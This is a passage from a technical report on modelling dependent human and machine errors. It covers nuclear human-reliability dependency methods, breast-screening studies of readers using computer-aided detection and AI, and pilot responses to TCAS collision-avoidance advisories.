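In newer methods, the analyst looks for the reason one failure leads to another. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021) describe the NRC's version, a companion to IDHEAS-ECA, in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*. The analyst takes two human failure events in order and checks whether they share a function or system, people, a location or a procedure, or occur close together in time. If none of these applies, the events count as independent. If they share a faulty procedure and there is no chance to recover, the second failure is certain.

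For the cases in between, the analyst can do a quick screening or a detailed analysis. In the screening, each remaining source of dependence gets an impact value, and the second event's probability becomes:

Dependent HEP = 1 − (1 − individual HEP) × the product, over all sources, of (1 − impact value)

In the detailed analysis, the analyst works out how the first failure changes the conditions for the second. For example, the first failure may leave the crew with less time or a mistaken understanding of the plant's state. The analyst then recalculates the HEP with IDHEAS-ECA.

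The guidance covers pairs of human failures, and wrong advice from an AI is not a human failure. An analyst could still treat it as one and combine IDHEAS-ECA's base value of 0.3 for misleading information with an individual HEP of 0.01. This gives 1 − 0.99 × 0.7, or about 0.31, which is within the measured range. The guidance also lets analysts group several earlier failures into one event, so they could group the closed valve with the wrong advice. That would represent part of the three-way conditional. However, Kichline and colleagues count only increases in probability, so IDHEAS-DEP has no negative dependence either.

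A Bayesian network can represent both reasons why human and AI errors coincide. The difficulty of the case would be a cause of both errors, and a separate link from the advice to the operator would represent its influence. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, a method from the University of California, Los Angeles, distinguish three types of dependence between human failures:

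- **Sequential:** the crew needs the second action only if the first has succeeded or failed, which an event tree already shows.
- **Shared cause:** both actions depend on the same condition, such as a confusing procedure, so a failure in one is evidence that the other is also at risk.
- **Evolving:** the first failure itself makes conditions worse, for example by adding stress.

The worked example covers only a shared cause. A crew has to open a relief valve by hand after the plant loses its AC power. Because the crew members have communicated correctly, the network lowers the probabilities of high stress and of poor teamwork, and the HEP for operating the wrong component falls by 2%, from 0.000457 to 0.000447. The true effect is smaller, because the calculation does not divide by the probability of successful communication, about 0.987. With that correction, the probability of poor teamwork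 falls from 0.438 to 0.436, not to 0.430.

The analyst would have learned much more from a failure. With the same input values, observing a communication error raises the probability of high stress from 0.33 to 0.79 and that of poor teamwork from 0.44 to 0.60. A network for AI advice would need similar values for operators who receive wrong recommendations. Training-simulator records are one possible source. In *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis*, Levine (2025) used them, among other sources, to set the probabilities in three networks of human error, and tested some of the results against German plant experience.

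Another approach comes from hardware, where engineers model a defect that could disable several identical pumps as one additional event that fails them all. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry, now does the same for human actions (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026, *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology*). The analyst groups actions that could plausibly fail for the same reason, describes that reason in a short narrative, and adds a shared event to the fault tree next to each individual failure. A further event sets a minimum joint probability to cover causes that nobody foresaw. In April 2026, peer reviewers found no fundamental flaws but asked for more documentation of the technical basis for identifying the groups.

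A wrong diagnosis that the crew accepts would be well modeled as a shared event, because it can defeat every action that depends on the diagnosis. Suppose a crew has three ways to restore cooling, each with an HEP of 0.01. If the failures were independent, the probability of all three would be one in a million. If the AI misdiagnoses 1% of such accidents and the crew follows 30% of the wrong diagnoses, the probability of the shared event is 0.003, or 3,000 times higher. For a crew that pursues the wrong goal and has less than an hour to recover, Thornsbury and colleagues recommend a value of 0.0005 when no other cause of failure contributes much. An analyst who used that value here would underestimate the probability of the shared event by a factor of six.

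### Judging before seeing the advice

Plants and clinics could also try to reduce the dependence itself, for example by having operators record their own judgment before they see the advice. The Handbook draft gives a similar example, in which a person checks a tax return by repeating the arithmetic a day later without looking at the earlier work. It assigns zero dependence for arithmetic slips, but high or complete dependence for misreading an ambiguous instruction, because the same person is likely to misread it the same way twice. Recording a judgment first likewise keeps the advice from influencing that judgment, but it doesn't remove the difficulty that the operator and the AI share. If both rely on the same faulty sensor, it may not help at all.

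The evidence for the procedure is moderate. In Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles, people who answered first followed fewer bad recommendations, especially under time pressure. Shi and colleagues' data fit this, since people without help were wrong less often on the questions that Sonnet got wrong, but they don't test it directly because nobody in the study answered first and then saw the advice.

People who have recorded an answer can still abandon it, as Hua and colleagues' participants often did when the face-matching system was wrong. Committing to an answer may also make people reject good advice. The general practitioners in Goddard's study prescribed first and often kept a wrong prescription when the advice was correct. But the study had no group that saw the advice first, so it is unclear whether prescribing first caused this.

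Offering several answers instead of one does not solve the problem either. Sonnet's candidate answers appeared in random order and without confidence ratings, so that people would not simply defer to its top answer. When that answer was wrong and another candidate was right, people who chose from the list still picked the right one only 11% of the time on one set of questions and 16% on another.

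A stricter procedure keeps the two judgments separate and does not let the operator revise. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (2026) describes independence, given the true state of the case, as an idealised setting in which neither side sees the other's output. Separate judgments come closer to this, but someone must then resolve disagreements. In Shi and colleagues' data, a perfect referee who chose between the human answer and Sonnet's would have been right 78% of the time, compared with 65% for Sonnet alone. The researchers tested automatic rules that chose by confidence, in 260 combinations of data and settings. Even the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than the better of the two sources.

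A simpler rule for alarms is to act whenever either the operator or the AI reports a fault. Nobody can override a correct warning, and the system fails only if both miss the fault. If each misses 1 fault in 100 and their misses have a correlation of 0.41, both miss about 0.004 of faults. That is about 40 times the 0.0001 found by multiplying the two rates, but less than half the failure rate of either alone. The rule also produces more false alarms. If the operator and the AI each raise one in 5% of normal cases, the plant has to respond in between 5% and 10% of normal cases.

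Recording the operator's judgment before they see the AI's advice helps the analyst, even if it does little for the operator. The analyst can compare this first judgment with the advice, the final decision and, once it is known, the correct answer for each case. The analyst can then calculate how often the first judgment and the advice are both wrong, and how often wrong advice changes a correct judgment.

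## What did breast screening show about human and machine errors that coincide?

Breast screening provides some of the best data on whether people and machines fail on the same cases, because a biopsy or a later examination usually shows which decisions were wrong. An expert reader, usually a radiologist, examines mammograms (breast X-rays) and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Since 1998, readers have been able to use computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas. The reader still has to judge whether a marked area is likely to be cancer.

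Researchers mainly report sensitivity, the share of cancers that readers recall or the software marks, and specificity, the share of women without cancer whom readers do not recall. The makers of early software accepted many false marks so that it would miss few cancers. One leading product marked up to 90% of cancers but placed about two marks on each woman's images.

### Two models of a reader with software

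In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) compared two models of this arrangement. Both treat the reader and the software as a single system that fails when the reader does not recall a woman who has cancer.

The "parallel detection" model follows the intended procedure. The reader first examines the images alone, then looks at the marks and checks any area they had overlooked. A cancer escapes detection only if the reader and the software both miss it, but the reader may also dismiss a cancer that one of them has detected. If these errors are independent, the result is:

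P(failure) = M × D + (1 − M × D) × C

Here M is the probability that the software misses the cancer, D the probability that the reader overlooks it, and C the probability that the reader dismisses a detected cancer. With illustrative values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, the probability of failure is 0.118 for the system and 0.28 for the reader alone.

Some cancers are hard for both the human and the machine to detect, so Strigini and colleagues add a covariance to M × D. The covariance is how often both miss a cancer minus how often both would miss one if their errors were independent. In the earlier example of faults that an AI and an operator both miss, it was 0.001 − 0.0001, or 0.0009.

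However, the model is hard to use because researchers cannot easily tell whether a reader overlooked a cancer or saw it and dismissed it. A mark may also change how the reader judges an area they had already noticed. *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (2005), by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, describes this effect in readers observed at work. One reader decided to recall a case because of a mark, and would probably not have done so without it. Other readers took the absence of a mark as evidence against cancer.

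The "sequential operation" model makes no assumption about how the marks affect the reader. The analyst sorts cancers into classes, such as easy and difficult, and estimates four values for each class *x*:

- *p(x)*, the share of cancers in the class
- *m(x)*, the probability that the software misses the cancer
- *h(x)*, the probability that the reader fails when the software has marked the cancer
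- *t(x)*, the increase in the reader's failure probability when the software has missed it

The overall probability is then:

P(failure) = the sum, over all classes, of p(x) × [h(x) + m(x) × t(x)]

This is the earlier event tree for right and wrong advice, drawn once for each class. If *t* is 0, the reader fails equally often whether or not the software misses the cancer. If *t* is 1, the reader is right only when the software is right.

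### Better software, but on the wrong cases

Strigini and colleagues illustrate the model with invented but realistic values:

| Class | Share in the trial | Share in the field | Software misses (*m*) | Reader fails, cancer marked (*h*) | Reader fails, cancer missed by software | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Difficult | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

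The failure probability is 0.143 for easy cancers (0.14 + 0.07 × 0.04) and 0.605 for difficult ones (0.40 + 0.41 × 0.50). Weighting these by each class's share of cancers gives an overall failure probability of 0.235 in the trial and 0.189 in the field.

Suppose the designers can cut the software's misses tenfold for either easy or difficult cancers. Improving it on easy cancers lowers the probability of failure in the field only to 0.187, while improving it on difficult ones lowers it to 0.171. However, the software's overall miss rate falls from 10.4% to 4.7% with the improvement on easy cancers, but only to 6.7% with the other. A buyer who compared the two versions by average sensitivity would therefore pick the wrong one.

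The same formula, written with averages over all cancers, shows why:

P(failure) = average h + average m × average t + covariance of m and t

In the field, this is 0.166 + 0.104 × 0.086 + 0.014 = 0.189. The covariance is positive because the software misses most often in the class where its misses most increase the readers' chance of failure. An analyst who had only the averages would leave out the covariance and get 0.175. Even with perfect software, the failure probability would be 0.166, because readers also fail on cancers that the software marks.

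These predictions assume that readers respond to the new software as they did to the old. Strigini and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for small improvements. Fewer than 1% of screened women have cancer, so readers rarely see the software miss a cancer and may not notice that it has improved.

*t* can be high even if the software does not influence the reader. Suppose a class contains two kinds of cancer in equal numbers, and the reader and the software, working separately, both miss 10% of the first kind and 50% of the second. The reader then misses 43% of the cancers that the software misses and 24% of those it marks, so *t* is 0.19 although the reader never sees the marks. Here too, only unaided readings of the same cases can separate shared difficulty from the software's influence.

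### Shared difficulty and influence

In a British trial, 50 readers each examined 180 cases with and without the software, and their average sensitivity and specificity did not differ significantly. The software had missed only about 15 of the 60 cancers in the trial. To learn more about such misses, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, gave 20 of these readers a new set of 60 cases with the software's marks. Thirty were cancers, and the software had missed 20 of them. The readers did so badly that the researchers asked 19 others to examine the same cases without the software. Sensitivity was 52% with the software and 68% without it.

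| What the software did | Cancers | Correct decisions with software | Correct decisions without software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |

The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. The first group also knew from the British trial that the software was sensitive, and nobody warned them that it would now miss two thirds of the cancers. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram, judging by the opinions of experienced readers. Excluding these six, sensitivity was 61% with the software and 73% without it, still a significant difference.

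Readers with the software failed on 79% of the cancers it left unmarked and 19% of those it marked correctly, a gap of 60 percentage points. Readers who never saw any marks failed on 54% and 10% of the same two groups, a gap of 44 points. Most of the apparent dependence between human and machine errors was therefore present without any influence from the software, and an analyst who attributed the whole 60-point gap to the missing marks would overstate their effect. The British trial allows the same comparison with better data, because each reader saw the same cancers with and without the software.

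| Data | Gap in reader failure with software | Gap without software | Share of the gap present without software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up studies, unmarked against correctly marked cancers | 0.79 − 0.19 = 0.60 | 0.54 − 0.10 = 0.44 | 73% |
| Same, without six probably invisible cancers | 0.67 − 0.19 = 0.48 | 0.46 − 0.10 = 0.36 | 75% |
| British trial, all missed against correctly marked cancers | 0.594 − 0.124 = 0.47 | 0.571 − 0.140 = 0.43 | 92% |

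The remaining 0.16 in the first row is the best estimate of influence available from these two groups. The readers with the software also did worse on correctly marked cancers, so the estimate allows for a general difference between the groups, but it assumes that this difference was the same for every kind of cancer.

In the British trial, the software probably had a small influence on readers' decisions. Readers often changed their minds between the two readings, with or without good reason. On cancers that the software missed, 89 decisions were worse with the software and 73 were better. On cancers that it marked, 113 were worse and 147 were better. The difference between the two groups of cancers was statistically significant.

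One reason for the stronger influence in the follow-up may be that more cancers had no marks. Most images in the British trial had at least one mark, and most unmarked images were normal. Readers therefore had good reason to find an unmarked image reassuring, but this habit did harm when the researchers included nine unmarked cancers.

The unaided column matters as much to an analyst as the software's influence on readers. The earlier formula for wrong advice needs *e*, the probability that an operator who rejects the advice fails anyway. In the British trial, unaided readers failed on 24.7% of all cancers but on 57.1% of those the software missed. That is close to THERP's "high dependence", even though these readers had not seen the software's marks. With *e* at 57.1% and *f*, the probability of following the wrong advice, at about 0.05, the formula gives the observed failure rate of 59%.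 Using the overall rate of 24.7% for *e* would give 28%, less than half the observed rate.

Readers can also recall a woman with cancer for the wrong reason. In *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues describe a later analysis of the areas that readers in the British trial had marked as suspicious. In about 13.5% of the recalls of women with cancer, the area that prompted the recall was not cancerous. The analysis also showed that readers were less likely to detect a cancer the software had not marked, or to consider it malignant, when they used the software.

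### Weaker and stronger readers

The British trial's flat average also hid opposite effects on different readers. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) used regression to find the combinations of reader ability and cancer difficulty in which the software helped or hindered. It measured each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without the software, and each reader's ability as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, also without the software.

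With the software, the 44 weaker readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), while the six strongest readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult ones (3.4 to 25.7). These changes amount to about 32 more recalls in the first group and 13 fewer in the second, among roughly 3,000 decisions, so neither effect is visible in the average. A clinic with stronger readers or more difficult cancers could get a worse overall result from the same software.

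Strong readers plausibly lose most on difficult cancers, because weaker readers would miss many of these anyway. The software marked 82% of the easier cancers but only 27% of the difficult ones, so it helped least with the cancers where strong readers were most useful.

This result comes from only 89 decisions by six people, and Povyakalo and colleagues set the group boundaries after seeing where the effects appeared. They also chose the strongest readers by their unaided scores, so some of the drop could be due to luck in those scores. Luck alone would not normally put these readers below the rest, yet their sensitivity on difficult cancers fell from 40% to about 26% with the software, below the 29% that the others achieved without it. The finding is a good reason to test for such effects elsewhere, but it does not give a reliable estimate of their size.

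### What the Swedish trial's average leaves open

Current AI has done much better on average. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI-supported group, the AI helped radiologists detect cancers and sorted the examinations for reading by one radiologist or two.

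Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio of these rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This interval excludes the 20% increase that the researchers had set as their limit but is compatible with no change. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that sensitivity was also higher with AI for women with extremely dense breasts, at 71.1% compared with 60%, so the benefit extended beyond the easiest images.

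This is strong evidence that the whole arrangement worked better than standard double reading in Sweden. Any harm from wrong AI output is already part of the result. But nobody can work out *t* from these averages, because very different degrees of dependence could produce the same sensitivity. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI missed 10% of the cancers:

| Dependence | Readers fail when AI misses | Readers fail when AI is right | Overall failure | Overall failure if AI misses 20% |
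|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 50% | 16.1% | 19.5% | 22.9% |
| Stronger | 95% | 11.1% | 19.5% | 27.9% |

Both rows match the trial's sensitivity of 80.5%. If a new X-ray machine doubled the AI's miss rate and readers responded as before, only the arrangement in the first row would still have a lower failure rate than standard reading, which fails 26.2% of the time. A risk model has to cover such changes, so building one requires separate failure rates for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong.

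Sorting the examinations can also create dependence. If the AI scores a cancer too low, one radiologist examines the images instead of two, so a single error removes both the warning and the second reader.

### When current AI misses a cancer

Some cancers are still difficult for both people and current AI to detect. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system* covers more than a million Norwegian screening examinations. The 10% of examinations with the highest AI scores contained 93% of the cancers that readers had detected at screening, but only 38% of the interval cancers. This is partly because some interval cancers were not visible at screening. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists who looked back at 46 interval cancers saw no sign of 19 of them. An AI system had marked the right place in 16 of the 46, so it could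 have helped with some of the cancers that people missed.

AI and human readers also make different kinds of errors. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel et al., 2025) found that cancers missed only by AI had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those missed only by human readers. However, these 26 cancers were selected because the AI and the readers had disagreed about them, so the study cannot show how often both miss the same cancer.

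AI advice appears to have strongly influenced readers in a recent British experiment. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten screening readers examined 60 cases without AI and again with it six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, so their miss rate rose from 29% to 61%. This gives an *f* of (0.61 − 0.29) ÷ 0.71, or about 0.45, well above the 0.05 from the older British trial.

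Some of this fall in sensitivity may have occurred because the readers became more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round. That would also explain why their median specificity on normal cases that the AI wrongly marked rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. Every reader worked without AI first, and no group repeated the task without it, so the experiment cannot separate this effect from the effect of the AI's advice. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the readers had little experience of using AI.

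Eye tracking may help explain what happened. On the missed cancers, Taib's readers fixed their gaze slightly less often with AI (0.44 times per second) than without it (0.47). AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes another experiment, in which radiologists with AI spent more time looking at marked areas and less at the rest of the breast. That saves effort when the marks are right, but it makes an unmarked cancer easier to overlook.

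When a radiologist and an AI make the same error, the AI may have influenced the radiologist, or the case may have been hard for both. Researchers can separate these explanations better by altering the AI's advice, because its errors then need not fall on hard cases. Filippo Pesapane's team did this with six radiologists and 200 examinations, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. They shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category on the scale radiologists use to rate suspicion. The radiologists followed 36.1% of the altered advice when they saw it first. When they had already given their own judgment, they still changed a correct answer to the wrong one in 33.9% of cases, so judging first gave little protection.

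Heatmaps showing which areas had influenced the AI roughly halved both rates, a much larger benefit than explanations had in the pneumonia and heart failure vignettes. But the radiologists always used the heatmaps last, after more practice with the cases. If the heatmaps still reflected the AI's original analysis, they may also have conflicted with the altered advice and exposed its errors in a way that heatmaps for a real AI mistake would not.

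The least experienced radiologists in this study followed altered advice 41.7% of the time, compared with 30.0% for the most experienced. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, found a similar pattern with simulated AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced readers in their study rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, while very experienced readers went from 82.3% to 45.5%. The gap for inexperienced readers is 0.60, the same as for unmarked cancers in Alberdi's follow-up. Difficulty explained most of the gap in Alberdi's follow-up, but Dratsch and colleagues had no unaided readings to check whether it also explained theirs.

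The same problem affects data on AI as a first reader. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, asked radiologists to review the findings of a first reader, either another radiologist or an AI. Across both kinds of first reader, the reviewing radiologists missed 32 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed, but only 13 of the 316 that the first reader had found. The AI had correctly marked all 13, and the radiologists then dismissed them.

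Radiologists were also better at correcting the AI's errors than a colleague's, mainly by rejecting its false marks. This extra scrutiny did not make up for the AI's larger number of false marks. Final accuracy was 80.8% with the AI as first reader and 85.0% with a radiologist as first reader.

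## How does aviation model pilots' responses to collision-avoidance advisories?

Airline pilots have less than a minute to act on an advisory from TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system on large passenger aircraft, and the rules require them to obey it. Aviation researchers have therefore concentrated on whether pilots respond, how fast and how strongly.

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft by exchanging radio signals with their transponders, which report identity and altitude. It first gives the crew a traffic alert. If a collision looks possible, it then issues a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

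According to *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023), a study from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, the time threshold for an advisory ranges from 15 seconds before the closest approach at low altitude to 35 seconds at high altitude. In core European airspace, an advisory occurs about every 7,259 flight hours. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the collision rate for jet transports at about one in 650 million flight hours. Collisions are too rare for anyone to test a new version of the system by counting them, so its safety case rests on simulated encounters, often millions of them.

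### The standard pilot

Each simulation needs a rule for how the pilot responds. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body for air transport, defines a standard pilot who responds to a first advisory after 5 seconds and accelerates at 0.25 g (a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity) towards the required climb or descent rate. If the advisory changes, the pilot responds after 2.5 seconds, accelerating at 0.35 g if the new advisory reverses the direction or requires a higher rate, and at 0.25 g otherwise. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which tests TCAS for the U.S. aviation authority, uses the same values in its simulations.

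TCAS itself also uses the 5-second delay when it chooses an advisory. Katz and colleagues explain that the software projects a climb and a descent, each starting after the delay, and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. It then selects the weakest advisory that gives enough separation, 400 feet in their example. If the pilot responds differently than projected, that advisory may be too weak.

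Suppose two aircraft fly level towards each other at the same altitude. Twenty-five seconds before they meet, one crew gets an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. After the initial delay, the standard pilot takes about 3 seconds to reach that rate, and has climbed about 460 feet when the aircraft pass. The table gives the vertical separation at that moment for other responses.

| First crew's response | Other aircraft stays level | Other crew follows an advisory to descend |
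|---|---|---|
| Standard | 460 feet | 920 feet |
| 5 seconds late | 340 feet | 800 feet |
| Weak (500 feet per minute) | 160 feet | 620 feet |
| None | 0 | 460 feet |
| Opposite (descends) | 460 feet | 0 |

A crew that descends instead of climbing still misses an aircraft that stays level, but it collides with one that obeys its own advisory.

### Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 were approaching each other at the same altitude over Überlingen in southern Germany. TCAS advisories called for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, but an air traffic controller had just told the Tupolev's crew to descend. They followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

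In the earlier event tree, the Tupolev crew's response counts as a wrong override. They rejected the correct advisory and followed the controller's instruction instead, and a single probability of "not responding" leaves out the manoeuvre they made as a result. Under ICAO's current procedures, pilots are to follow the advisory even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

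The software also contributed. Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009) note in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* that TCAS never reversed its first advisories, although a reversal might have prompted the crews to avoid the collision. Version 7.1 changed the reversal logic. It also replaced the spoken message "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off", because unexpectedly many pilots had responded to the old message by climbing or descending faster.

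### The risk ratio

The usual measure of a collision-avoidance system's benefit is the risk ratio:

Risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision with the system) ÷ P(near mid-air collision without it)

In a near mid-air collision, two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A ratio of 0.1, or 10%, means that the system prevents nine out of ten of these encounters.

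Espindle and colleagues simulated 500,000 encounters based on U.S. radar data and compared the results with earlier ones for European encounters. These are the ratios for version 7.1:

| Situation | U.S. encounters | European encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Both crews respond as standard | 1.59% | 2.0% |
| One crew ignores its advisories | 9.61% | 20.2% |
| The other aircraft has no TCAS | 12.29% | 22.1% |

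One unresponsive crew thus raises the risk sixfold in the U.S. encounters and tenfold in the European ones, where more aircraft were hard to track because they were climbing or descending. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) gives ICAO's targets as 4% when both aircraft have a system and 18% when only one does. One unresponsive crew is enough to miss the 4% target, which a safety case would easily meet if it assumed perfect responses.

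The upgrade to version 7.1 lowered the European ratio with one unresponsive crew from 23.1% to 20.2%. If that crew responded, the ratio would fall much further, to 2.0%.

In the simulations, one crew's failure to respond can also make the other crew's correct response hazardous. With one unresponsive crew in the U.S. encounters, 4.27 of the 9.61 percentage points come from near collisions that would not have happened without TCAS. With two standard crews, these induced near collisions account for 0.31 points.

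### What pilots do

The best data on real responses come from radar, because the aircraft's transponder reports each advisory to the ground. *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2018) analysed 80,955 U.S. encounters from 2008 to 2016 in which the first advisory was to climb or descend. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined a year of data from core European airspace for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. The data contained 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds, of which 1,032 could be assessed. These are the most recent large-scale European figures.

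| Data | What counts as following | Share that followed |
|---|---|---|
| U.S., climb or descend | At least 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds | 56% |
| U.S., without approaches to parallel runways | Same | 62% |
| Europe, all types, strict method | Required rate after 8 seconds | 38% |
| Europe, all types, strict method | Required rate after 12 seconds | 55% |
| Europe, all types, lenient method | Enough change in rate after 8 seconds | 55% |
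| Europe, climb or descend, lenient method | Same | 31% |

At 8 seconds, the strict method can fail even a perfect response, because a standard pilot in level flight needs 5 seconds to react and another 3.1 to reach 1,500 feet per minute. It also classed 34% of responses as "opposite", mostly those of pilots who were climbing or descending fast and had not yet levelled off. Under the lenient method, which allows for the reaction time and the initial vertical rate, pilots went the wrong way in only 1% of cases, responded too weakly in 31% and did not respond in 9%.

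The U.S. and European figures for climb and descend advisories also differ largely because the studies count different responses as following. If weak responses are included, the European share rises from 31% to 70%, close to the U.S. figure. An analyst who took an error probability from these studies without its definition could be wrong by a factor of two, or by a factor of more than thirty for opposite responses.

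Pilots themselves report better compliance. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* cites a survey of 3,800 pilots that led to an estimate that crews do not follow about 11% of advisories. This is close to the 10% of European cases in which pilots did not respond or responded in the opposite direction, so pilots may have counted weak responses as compliance.

A smaller set of 79 advisories, recorded on board aircraft of four European airlines, supports the standard model's timing. Pilots' average delay in responding to first advisories was close to 5 seconds, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 seconds. But most of the accelerations were below the model's values.

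None of these rates can be used as a human error probability without adjustment. U.S. pilots may decline an advisory if they can see the other aircraft and stay clear of it. Another radar analysis, which Londner and Moss cite, found that 51% of U.S. advisories occurred when the aircraft were already separated by the normal 500 feet. Many of the pilots who did not respond probably made a reasonable decision, but radar does not show whether they could see the other aircraft.

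### The cost of using an average

Validation studies often allow for unresponsive crews with a simple formula, in which *R* is the probability of responding:

P(near collision) = R × P(both respond) + (1 − R) × P(one ignores)

Here P(both respond) and P(one ignores) are the probabilities of a near collision in those two situations. With the U.S. risk ratios and an *R* of 0.62, the formula gives 0.62 × 1.59% + 0.38 × 9.61%, or 4.6%. But it leaves out encounters in which neither crew responds, where the ratio is 100% because TCAS prevents nothing. If each crew responded independently with probability 0.62, neither would respond in 0.38 × 0.38, or 14%, of encounters, and the overall ratio would be about 20%. The true figure could be lower if crews respond more often when the danger is real, or higher if the same circumstances lead both crews to ignore their advisories.

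The response rate also varies greatly between encounters. Londner and Moss found that pilots followed only 29% of advisories to reverse a climb or descent, and 7% of such advisories during approaches to parallel runways. On these approaches, following an advisory to climb usually means abandoning the landing because of an aircraft that the pilot can often see.

They then simulated nearly four million encounters in two ways. In one, every pilot had a 66% probability of responding. In the other, the probability varied by encounter but still averaged 66%. Compared with the fixed probability, the varying one raised the risk ratio by 21% when both aircraft had TCAS and by 11% when only one did. The risk was higher because pilots were less likely to respond in the encounters where responding would have helped most. Breast screening had a similar covariance that was not visible in the averages.

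The 21% may be too high. The simulation based the response probabilities for its dangerous encounters on real encounters with similar geometry. In some of those, the pilots probably had the other aircraft in sight and could safely ignore the advisory.

### Designing the advice around an uncertain pilot

TCAS treats the standard pilot response as certain and relies on a large set of hand-written rules to handle other responses. For its successor, ACAS X, researchers at Lincoln Laboratory included uncertainty about the pilot's response in the calculation. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, 2011) describes an early version of this approach.

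In the model, a near collision has a penalty of 1 and a first advisory has a penalty of 0.01, so an advisory is worth issuing only if it lowers the probability of a near collision by more than about one percentage point. A computer worked backwards from the closest approach to calculate the expected penalty of every possible advisory in each situation, and stored the results in tables. The system on the aircraft uses these tables to select the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

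In these calculations, the pilot has a 1 in 6 chance of responding in each second after the first advisory, which gives an average delay of 5 seconds. About 13% of pilots have still not responded after 10 seconds. For a changed advisory, the chance is 1 in 4 and the average delay is 3 seconds. The first delay has a standard deviation of about 5.5 seconds, so it varies much more than in the onboard recordings. The model describes a typical pilot poorly, but it prevents the optimisation from relying on a prompt response.

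Changing the pilot model changed the advice the system gave. In the first version of the model, pilots who did not respond to a changed advisory stopped following any advisory, while in the second they usually kept following the old one. With the second version, the system reversed a descent in more situations, because the pilot might keep descending for some seconds after the reversal. It also sometimes told a descending pilot to descend faster, something that was never worthwhile in comparable situations under the first version.

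The system also estimates whether the pilot is responding. Each second, it compares the aircraft's vertical rate with the rates that different responses would produce, and updates the probability of each response by Bayes' rule. It can then choose its next advisory using these probabilities.

RTCA, which sets U.S. standards for aviation electronics, accepted ACAS X in September 2018, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018). In 2022, ICAO described the airliner version, ACAS Xa, as an additional option for meeting its requirements. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* cites a validation study that found a safety benefit over TCAS of 16% to 24% when pilots follow the advisories and 47% when one crew does not, with about 60% fewer advisories.

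*Robustness of optimized collision avoidance logic to modeling errors* (2010) raised an early concern that even optimised advice can depend too heavily on the model behind it. The Dutch study tested this by randomly varying sensor errors and pilot responses in each simulated encounter. The conventional method often underestimated the probability of a near collision, and by more for ACAS Xa than for TCAS. Pilot performance contributed more to the remaining risk than encounter type or sensor errors did, and unresponsive pilots made a much larger difference than the choice between the two systems.

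### What carries over to AI advice?

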